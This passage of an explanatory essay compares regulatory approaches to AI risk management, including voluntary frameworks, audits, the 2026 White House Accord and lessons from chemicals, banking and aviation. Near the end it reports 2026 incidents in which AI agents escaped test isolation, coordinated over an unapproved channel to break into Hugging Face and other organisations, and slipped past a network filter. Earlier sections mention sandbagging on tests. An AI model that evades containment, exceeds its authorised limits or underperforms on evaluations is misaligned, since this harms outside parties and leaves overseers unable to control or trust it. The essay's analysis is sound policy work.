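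Adding up the small harms from many low-risk systems costs money, which offsets some of the savings from sorting by risk. Inspecting 4,000 chatbots for one day each would take about eighteen inspectors a full year. Complaints are a cheaper source of information if someone groups them by type of problem as well as by company. Five complaints about one shop's chatbot look trivial, but grouping could show that they are among 20,000 complaints about invented refund policies.

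The regulator may also have an advantage over river inspectors, because thousands of chatbots may run on the same few general-purpose models, whereas each farm has its own drains. If most of the false answers come from one model, its developer might fix them for every shop at once. But to know which developer to ask, the regulator needs to know which model each chatbot runs on, and a shop in the lowest tier has no duty to disclose that.

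## How do regulators use companies' own risk management?

Under the enterprise risk management model, the regulator supervises how each company handles its risks instead of judging every product. This approach relies on what companies already know. A company that built a chatbot for a shop knows which AI model it runs on, and its support staff could probably list the chatbot's usual mistakes. A regulator would need months to collect the same information from thousands of suppliers.

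### A risk register at a hiring company

Banks, oil companies and hospitals managed risk this way long before AI. Managers usually start with a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong. They give each risk an owner, a named person who is accountable for it. They state the company's risk appetite, which is how much of that risk it will accept in pursuit of its goals. Then they add controls, such as tests, passwords and approval rules, to keep the risk within that limit. Part of the register at a company that sells hiring software might look like this.

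| Risk | Owner | Appetite | Control | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks older applicants too low | Head of product | Over-50s selected at no less than 90% of the rate for younger applicants | Test every new version before release | Internal auditors repeat some tests each quarter |
| Applicants' data leaks | Head of security | No leak of more than 100 records | Encrypt files and limit access | An outside firm tries to break in once a year |
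| Customers leave because the service keeps crashing | Head of engineering | No more than one hour offline a month | Backup servers | Monthly report to managers |

In March the head of product tests a new version and finds that it selects applicants over 50 at 84 per cent of the rate for younger ones. She has to fix it or ask senior managers for an exception. Internal auditors, who don't work for her, later check the records and might find that her team released three updates that month but tested only the first. They report this to a committee of the board, which can order more testing. The managers add untested updates to the register, and the cycle starts again.

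The crashing servers are in the same register because enterprise risks are risks to the company. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) contrasts two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on their objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A company following the general standard could address the first risk in the table by insuring itself against discrimination lawsuits. This would reduce the company's own risk but leave applicants over 50 no better off. Regulators who rely on enterprise risk management therefore have to get companies to count harm to outsiders and to reduce that harm rather than shift its cost to others.

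### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known American guidance is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, which divides risk management into four functions. Kaminski traces it to NIST's earlier cybersecurity framework, which drew on enterprise risk management.

- **Govern** covers who is responsible, what training they get and how staff can raise concerns. It applies throughout the other three.
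- **Map** means describing what the system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. The hiring company might learn at this point that customers use its tool to pick warehouse staff, although it trained the tool on office workers' résumés.
- **Measure** means choosing tests, running them and recording what they can't show. The company would compare how the tool ranks warehouse applicants of different ages, for example.
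- **Manage** means deciding which risks to deal with first and what to do about them. The company might block warehouse jobs until it has retrained the tool, then watch for the same problem elsewhere.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves the level of acceptable risk to each organisation and any laws that apply to it, so two companies could follow the framework carefully and make opposite decisions about the same tool. NIST also doesn't certify companies, so those that claim to follow the framework may have put very different amounts of work into it.

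ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements that an outside certifier can check. The certifier looks at whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibility, assesses the impact of its systems, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. A certificate usually lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

The certificate covers only the company's management system, in the parts of the business that the company submitted for assessment. It doesn't show that a particular hiring tool is fair, and an employer choosing software could easily mistake it for a safety label. But it is better evidence that somebody runs the tests than the vendor's word alone.

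ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework give little help with models that can perform many different tasks. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 and similar standards mainly address narrow AI, which is built for particular tasks. They also find that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. NIST has added guidance on generative AI, but the most detailed rules for frontier models are those developers have written for themselves.

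### From a hacking test to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is an example of a frontier safety framework. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as either killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that closed one hospital for a week would probably not qualify, though OpenAI says its other safety measures also cover smaller harms.

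OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability most closely: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To qualify, a danger has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI keeps a separate research list for some abilities it can't yet measure well, such as acting for long periods without human direction. Each tracked ability has two thresholds, which for cybersecurity are roughly as follows.

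| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must then do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful software flaws automatically | Protect the model from theft, add safeguards against misuse before outside release, and add safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for this level |

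Testers then must find out which threshold a model has reached. They might put it in an isolated copy of a company's network and tell it to steal a specific file without further help. If it gets the file, they have evidence of a High capability. If it fails, they learn less, because they may have given it poor tools or it may have performed below its real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI suspects sandbagging, its policy is to use methods that overcome it or to assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability.

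The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior OpenAI staff. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees them, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the highest threshold for cyber capabilities. It based this on tests and expert assessments. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached the threshold, so someone at OpenAI had to decide how much doubt was enough to act on.

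Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in had made the company's work on monitoring and containing models more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. OpenAI had a good reason to do this, because the 2025 version told it to halt at the Critical level without specifying the safeguards that would let it continue. But the company was also revising its limit just as one of its models approached it, which created an obvious temptation to loosen the limit.

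OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers research, internal use and outside release, and describes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The company also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, so its process can block a model.

### When should regulators supervise management?

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer set out the main theory in 2003, calling the approach management-based regulation. Food safety was one of their examples. A regulator who wants safe fruit juice could order every factory to heat it to the same temperature, or set a maximum number of bacteria per litre and let each factory decide how to meet it. Under management-based regulation, the regulator could instead make each factory work out where germs might get into its juice, write a plan to stop them, and keep records showing that it follows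 the plan.

Requiring a fixed method works well when factories are much alike. Setting a limit on the result works when they differ, provided that inspectors can measure the result cheaply. Coglianese and Lazer argued that supervising management makes most sense when companies are diverse and results are hard to measure, because the regulator then can't specify either the method or the result.

Coglianese and Colton Crum, a computer scientist, applied this theory to AI in their 2025 paper *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that guardrails, or fixed rules, are useful only if the regulator knows where the technology is heading. AI systems differ in their purpose, design and training data, and they keep changing. A fixed rule may also fail to solve the problem it was written for. If lawmakers ban race as an input to hiring software, for example, the software can still discriminate by using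 postcode as a proxy for race. Such a ban could even stop developers from checking for discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum compare this kind of regulation to a leash, which gives a dog room to move while a person holds the other end. For AI, that would mean requiring companies to repeatedly plan for possible harms, carry out the plan, check the results and correct what went wrong. Stricter rules might include more frequent monitoring, fuller disclosure of test results or a regulator's approval of the company's plan. Coglianese and Crum would decide how strict to be by asking what the worst outcome could be and whether the system has caused trouble before. As a first guess at which systems need these rules, they suggest asking whether the law would regulate a person doing the same job.

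One paper applies the idea of supervision to the Uber crash in Tempe. An outside reviewer who had read the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night, which could have prevented the death. This is speculation, as the paper more or less admits, but it shows how supervision could catch a danger that no existing rule covered.

They don't reject all fixed rules. An automatic brake has one job and an inspector can test it, so it should meet the same standard as any other brake. Lawmakers might also require chatbots to answer questions about self-harm with the number of a crisis line. They disagree with supporters of firmer rules mainly about how many AI risks suit fixed rules. The number is probably higher than the metaphor implies, since bans on particular uses, such as nudification apps, don't require officials to predict where the technology is going.

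Regulation that relies on a company's own risk management also depends on the company's incentives. Coglianese and Crum liken harmful AI to a dog that was trained to bite, one that was badly trained, or one that refuses to obey. A company has good reason to fix a badly trained model. But if it profits from the harm, as a social media company might from posts that keep distressed teenagers watching, its own risk managers are unlikely to stop it.

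The theory recommends supervising management when results are hard to measure, but in those cases it is also hard to tell whether the supervision works. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution and fewer foodborne illnesses after governments adopted planning rules. Those findings were possible because researchers could measure emissions and count sick people.

### From advice to legal duty

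A government can influence a company's risk management without ordering it to do anything. NIST's guidance, for example, gives companies a common vocabulary and a process they would otherwise have to invent. An employer can demand that a vendor follow the guidance, and an injured job applicant's lawyer can compare it with what the vendor did.

A safe harbour rewards companies that manage risk well by giving them some legal protection. Since 2018, for example, Ohio has given companies a defence against some data breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's for cybersecurity. A similar defence for AI would encourage a company to test its hiring tool, but it could also leave a rejected applicant without compensation because the company had a good process. The court would still have to decide whether the company had followed that process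 or only documented it.

Lawmakers can go further and require a plan. An official can then penalise a developer that has none, but the requirement is easy to satisfy if the law doesn't say what the plan must contain. The developer of the cyber-capable model could comply by writing only that it "takes appropriate steps before release".

A duty to follow the plan makes the company's own promises enforceable. If a developer promises to test every new version for hacking ability and skips one, it breaks the law. California already requires the largest frontier developers both to publish a plan and to follow it. But this duty also makes specific promises risky. A company that promises 200 hours of outside testing breaks its promise if it stops at 190, while a rival that promises "rigorous testing" can stop at 20. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by listing what a plan must contain, but each item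 they add brings them closer to the fixed rules they were trying to avoid.

Audits are meant to show whether companies do any of this. The simplest kind compares a company's records with its risk management plan, for instance by checking that each version has a test report. A harder kind assesses whether the plan is good, which may involve rerunning the tests or trying to bypass the safeguards. Coglianese and Crum think some auditing is essential, because companies otherwise tend to produce plans for show.

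People disagree about who should see the auditors' findings. Supporters of enterprise risk management argue that staff will write less honestly if the public can read their work, and that competitors may learn trade secrets. Kaminski says this conflicts with the public accountability model, and doubts that companies will reduce risks to the public if outsiders never see what they do. Letting a regulator read everything in confidence partly solves the problem, as long as the regulator has enough staff to read it.

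### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments. It is close to pure enterprise risk management, since it has most of the usual parts and no law requires them.

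Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking into systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. A committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

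The outside auditor is the most useful addition, because developers still do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common government auditor and sets no single method of testing. The auditor's job is also worded narrowly, as assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). That presumably means as the company intended. If a developer chose to monitor one in every hundred sessions in which its agents use the internet, an auditor could confirm that it does so. None of the four layers sets a maximum level of risk for the company.

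Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and is only "morally binding". However, the Federal Trade Commission has for decades treated broken privacy promises as deception, so a company that signed the accord and then did nothing could conceivably face a similar claim under existing law. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses, would be much harder. The accord allows that lawmakers may later turn its steps into law.

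The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They "will aim to" have the board committees review compliance by that January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that they will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. The audits will be much more informative if those standards define what a good control is.

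### What has to be true of the company

Regulators who rely on a company's own risk management assume that the company knows more about the risk than anyone else. This is usually true of how a product works, but less true of what happens after somebody buys it. The developer of a cyber-capable model doesn't know which hospitals have working backups, and an intelligence agency may know far more about the attackers. A company may also discover what its model can do only after the model has done it, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face.

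The company's interests also have to overlap enough with the public's. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that attackers will use a model to cause $2 billion of damage, of which the developer would pay $200 million. A safeguard that prevents the attack costs $10 million a year. On average, it saves the public and the company together $40 million a year, but it saves the developer only $4 million. A competent risk manager who thinks only of the company will reject the safeguard, even if her risk register, controls and audits are all in order. Improving those procedures would not change the calculation, but the law can change it by imposing fines or liability.

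Someone who sees a problem must also be able to raise it and influence the decision. An engineer who wants to delay a launch may be arguing with the person who sets her pay, a week before a competitor releases its own model. She could take her objection to an advisory group, but in most companies the managers who can overrule the group also choose its members.

Finally, the documents have to describe what people actually do. A developer might promise in its plan that an engineer will review every warning about its agents within an hour. An auditor who reads only the plan won't learn that 400 warnings arrive on a typical night, when two engineers are on duty.

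## Do companies manage the risks of their AI well when the law leaves it to them?

Chemical makers, banks and aircraft manufacturers were managing their own risks, with varying amounts of government supervision, long before AI developers were. Researchers have compared some of these companies' promises and predictions with the pollution they released and the loans that went bad. Companies generally did better when outsiders could check their work. The evidence on AI is much more limited, and the most informative part of it dates from 2026.

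### The chemical industry's promise

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices.

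Each company set its own targets, as AI companies do in their frontier safety frameworks. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. The chief executive signed a yearly assessment of the company's own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

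King and Lenox tested the programme with a federal database in which factories report their releases of toxic chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

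Companies that polluted more than others of their size and type were more likely to be members of the programme. This is no criticism in itself, since they had the most to fix. But members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant in a straight comparison, but not when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test could estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, so it had less data. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

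The industry as a whole cut its emissions faster after 1990, but members kept improving at about their old rate while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners may have turned their attention to non-members. They also call the programme a possible "smoke screen", because a careless company could sign the same forms as a careful one and, after an accident, use them as evidence that it had followed accepted practice.

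Responsible Care seems to have reassured investors. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports that an accident at one chemical company used to lower the share prices of others, and that these losses became much smaller after the programme began. King worries in the same article that such programmes may gain "undue credence" with regulators. An AI company could benefit from a joint safety pledge in the same way, whether or not its models became any safer.

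King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the chemical industry later overcame some initial resistance and added part of what was missing: outside verification and a system for disciplining and helping companies that fell short. He and his colleagues then found that participants were more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated, though he says only that the changes seem to have helped.

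However, an industry can't always punish its own members, because antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on each other for breaking a joint agreement. This could be a problem for the companies coordinating their work on the White House Accord. A government regulator can threaten penalties that the industry can't. The American nuclear industry's self-regulatory body has twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

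### When the law requires a plan

Fourteen American states took a firmer approach to toxic chemicals in the 1990s. They required factories to study their production processes, write a plan to reduce pollution and file public progress reports, but let the factories choose their own goals and methods.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under planning laws with other plants, using data on just over 31,000 in total. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more, and were more likely to change their processes so that they produced less waste in the first place. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, the final report on a research grant that covered this study, put the difference at 30 per cent. Bennear's study is probably the best evidence that supervising a company's management can work. But the plants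 also had to report their progress publicly, so the result doesn't show what companies do when they can keep their plans private.

The figure also relies on what the plants reported. A plant had to report a chemical only if it used more than a certain amount, and a companion study in Massachusetts found that some plants kept using chemicals after their use had dropped below that level. Stavins and Miller describe a hypothetical plant that reports releasing 500 pounds of each of two chemicals one year, then 495 pounds of one and nothing for the other the next year. Its releases seem to have fallen from 1,000 pounds to 495, but they might be as high as 995. Up to 40 per cent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have come from this kind of gap in reporting.

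If plants in every state did this equally, the comparison between states would still be fair. But if planning laws gave plants an extra reason to drop below the reporting level, part of the 30 per cent isn't real.

Stavins and Miller expect planning laws to work best where better planning reliably lowers risk. That link is plausible for a factory, because a manager who lists every use of a solvent will probably find a few places to use less, which saves money. The link is less clear for AI, because a developer can write a thorough plan for controlling its agents and still not know how to make them behave as planned.

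Purely voluntary schemes can have some effect too. *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* estimates that state pollution-prevention programmes cut releases by 11 to 15 per cent a year. This contrasts with the Responsible Care results, and suggests that the design of a scheme and the companies it attracts matter more than whether it is voluntary.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied which companies keep such promises. Their sample was American factories subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to policing their own compliance. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Factories with poor compliance records were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel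 conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace ordinary enforcement.

For AI, this means that regulators can't trust every company's promises equally. They can be fairly confident in a developer that volunteers to monitor its agents if it already gets frequent inspections, but not if it volunteers after hiding two incidents, even though that may be the company they most want to believe.

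### Banks that graded their own loans

Banks have had a direct financial reason to underestimate risk. Regulators make each bank fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs the losses when borrowers don't repay. Under international rules that took effect in Germany in 2007, banks could use their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans were. Lower estimates reduced the capital a bank needed, which saved it money because capital is expensive.

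Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, examined German data on individual loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk. The banks that stood to gain most underreported the most. According to the 2016 working-paper version, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. A bank that expected 150 of its 10,000 loans to default, for example, would have seen 200 to 250 defaults. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

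AI developers have a similar incentive when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their own frameworks. If the head of testing concludes that a model falls just short of the "High" level for cyberattacks, the company avoids costly safeguards and perhaps a month's delay. She can reach that conclusion without lying by giving the model fewer attempts or worse tools. Researchers caught the German banks because loan defaults appear within a few years and anyone with the data can count them. No similar count would show that a developer had underestimated its model's capabilities.

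### Who pays the auditor?

Outside auditors can help with this, but companies usually choose and pay them. Polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire an auditor to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient one, and many auditors charged less than an honest audit would have cost.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year trial with the state's environmental regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, in which each factory got a randomly chosen auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians later repeated the measurements at some factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

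Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to the source of the auditor's pay and how much to the repeat measurements.

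The White House Accord has AI companies hire their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the trial. A regulator could instead assign the auditors, pay them from a fund that all the companies contribute to, and repeat some of their tests. The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than in Gujarat, where two technicians measuring the same chimney should get roughly the same number. Two teams testing the same AI model can get very different results because one is better at drawing out what it can do.

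Boeing's 737 MAX illustrates the danger of letting a company's employees inspect its products. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. For the MAX, Boeing added software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power over the tail than first planned, but key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

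In 2016 Boeing surveyed the employees who did this approval work, and 39 per cent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, according to a congressional committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Legally, these employees were working for the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

Delegation can work. The FAA had relied on it for decades while flying became extremely safe, and the people who built an aircraft usually know it best. The more specific failure is that Boeing made the software more dangerous after officials had formed their view of it. An AI developer could easily do the same by having evaluators test an agent that can only read web pages, then giving it a password and a company credit card before release.

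### How far AI resembles these industries

In all these cases, as with AI, the company knew more than the regulator, and much of the benefit of its safety spending went to other people. AI companies also share a reputation, so a serious accident at one could bring new laws for all of them. This gives careful developers a reason to pressure careless ones, as the larger chemical companies tried to do.

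The differences mostly make it harder to trust AI companies to manage their own risks. A chemical company that wants to emit less can install a filter that engineers already know will work. An AI company may have no such proven method, so it can fail even if it means well and takes care. Ziosi and colleagues report no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, and warn that emerging safety practices are often out of step with established risk management or may even undermine it.

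Researchers will also struggle to repeat studies like Bennear's for AI companies. She had yearly figures for 31,000 factories. Only a few companies build frontier models, they change their policies often, and there is no agreed measure of how much danger each company creates. But a regulator watching only a few companies can get to know each of them well, which no state could do with its factories.

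AI developers may also have better motives than German banks did. Some of their leaders and many of their employees say they fear what the technology could do, and an engineer who shares this fear is more likely to object to a risky launch. But the same fear may also lead her to believe that her company has to stay ahead of less responsible competitors.

### Grades for the frameworks

What developers have written is the easiest part of the AI record to examine. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, the organisation behind the cyber risk estimates, rated the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses and evaluates them, what it does to reduce them, and who is responsible.

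The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally didn't put a number on the risk they would accept or say which capabilities would make them stop developing a model. They also lacked a systematic way to look for dangers they hadn't thought of.

The low marks partly reflect SaferAI's views. It favours numerical limits, so a company that promises to keep the annual chance of a disaster below one in 10,000 will score better than one that admits it can't estimate the chance. But SaferAI also calculated that a company could reach 52 per cent by copying the best practices already in use among the twelve. A company that scores less can't blame an impossible standard, because its competitors have already written down the practices it would need to reach that mark.

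For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collects evidence about AI companies, including their policies, test results and treatment of whistleblowers. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A to F. In the December 2025 edition, the best overall grade among eight companies was a C+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI. None got better than a D for its preparations to prevent a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI.

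Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 policy changes. SaferAI also scored only documents. Responsible Care's codes might have scored well on a similar test because they listed over 100 good practices, but King and Lenox found no benefit to the companies that signed them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer hold back a model for lack of safeguards if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

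Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of its safety plans and regular reports on its models' risks, so the public may learn more about the company's thinking than before.

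The argument that a pause by one company would raise the total risk depends on what its competitors would do in the meantime. Suppose Anthropic's next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a less careful rival's model has a 2 per cent chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is about 3 per cent. If Anthropic pauses and the rival changes nothing, it falls to 2 per cent. The pause raises the total only if it adds more than one percentage point to the rival's risk, for example because Anthropic's customers switch to the rival's model. That could happen, but Anthropic is a poor judge of whether it would, because it makes money by continuing.

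The original pledge may also have done some good without ever being used, because employees could cite it in arguments with managers and other companies adopted similar policies. Defenders of that pledge could argue that a promise which lapses whenever a competitor is close behind will rarely apply, since in this industry one nearly always is. Anthropic's defenders can answer that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than an honest statement of what the company will do.

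The change also exposes a weakness in laws that make companies follow their own safety policies. California could penalise a developer for breaking its published promise to pause, but not easily if the developer withdrew the promise first.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a channel that OpenAI hadn't approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

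The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then OpenAI, which should have known its own systems best, apparently didn't know what hundreds of its agents had been doing.

At the end of July Anthropic, too, disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that its staff had set up incorrectly, some as far back as April. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer.

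Companies that reported nothing may have had better controls, or they may not have looked for anything to report. Outsiders can't tell which, just as they couldn't tell in New York whether an employer without a published audit was breaking the law. A regulator who punished only the companies that reported would discourage the others from reporting.

These incidents also happened during training and testing, before the release decisions that frontier safety frameworks had focused on. OpenAI's newer process covers those earlier stages too, but it is too early to say how well it works.

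The developers' response was more encouraging. Both companies disclosed what had happened, and METR and Redwood Research, another outside group, published their own findings on the Hugging Face attack. In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced that the company had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got past a network filter in September, OpenAI paused further training, testing and use of its most capable models with outside tools.

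These companies paused even though a few weeks' delay could lose a company its lead. Anthropic stopped work six months after dropping its promise to pause, so developers can stop work without a written pledge to do so. But the pauses came after agents had reached other people's systems, and each company decided for itself what to suspend and when it was safe to start again.

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a company can manage its own risks. According to a Reuters report of September 2026, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*, internal tests found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. OpenAI shelved its planned October public release. The company found the problem before customers did and gave up revenue because of it, which is what supporters of enterprise risk management say a good process should achieve.

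This one decision may be weak evidence of what OpenAI would do under less scrutiny, with a competitor's launch a week away. By late September, journalists and politicians were watching OpenAI closely, and another break-in would have been disastrous for it. Short and Toffel found that companies keep their promises under that sort of attention.

### Paper compliance

Some scholars think that regulation of this kind naturally produces good records instead of good behaviour. Michael Power, a British accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control rather than the work itself, and that the organisation then changes what it does to make itself easier to audit. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he added that people who expect blame start managing the risk to their own reputations. An engineer might write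 a long memo about a danger mainly so that nobody can later say she ignored it.

The American law professor Ari Waldman found something similar in how technology companies handle privacy. His *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) describes companies that appoint privacy officers, complete impact assessments and train their staff, while their products collect as much data as before. Lawyers and compliance staff interpret vague legal duties in ways that suit the business. Regulators and judges may then accept the paperwork as proof that the company obeyed the law, which in effect lets the company write its own rules.

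An AI developer could likewise have a risk committee, a 60-page framework and a certificate on its website, even though its testers get three days with each new model and the committee has never refused a launch. An auditor who checked only that the committee met and the testers filed their report would find nothing wrong.

Power and Waldman identify a real danger, but it isn't inevitable. The factories in Bennear's study also had to produce plans and reports, and their pollution seems to have fallen faster than elsewhere. Factories in Gujarat submitted misleading audits for years, then cut their pollution when the auditors began reporting accurately. In both cases, the paperwork concerned something an outsider could measure.

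People who want to keep enterprise risk management therefore usually propose adding outside inspection, as Coglianese and Crum do, and liability. Liability would give a developer a reason to care whether its controls work, but only if courts examine the controls themselves. If a judge accepts the framework and the certificate as sufficient proof of care, the developer's easiest defence is to produce more documents, as Waldman would predict.

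Inspectors can make the same mistake by checking only whether the forms exist. They would learn more by rerunning a random sample of the developer's past tests. If one in five of a company's safety tests was so badly done that its result is wrong, an inspector who repeats ten of them has an 89 per cent chance of including at least one bad test. She would still miss any danger the company never tested for, so she would also need access to the models and enough time to run her own tests.

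## Could AI be licensed as nuclear reactors are?

Under centralised licensing, a company can't start without a public authority's permission, so it has to persuade the authority. By contrast, an inspector who reruns a developer's tests and finds a danger still has to get somebody to stop the product. Nuclear reactors are the usual example of licensing, but the comparison causes confusion because people also compare AI with nuclear weapons.

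*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most of Hatz's categories concern the invention of nuclear technology, military strategy and international agreements. Only one, which she calls relatively new, concerns how a government keeps a dangerous domestic industry safe. An arms inspector looks for what a foreign government may be hiding, while a reactor inspector visits a company that has applied for permission and supplied its plans. We therefore can't infer from governments' trouble verifying arms treaties that licensing AI developers would fail, or from the safety record of power stations that an AI treaty would work.

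### One reactor in Georgia

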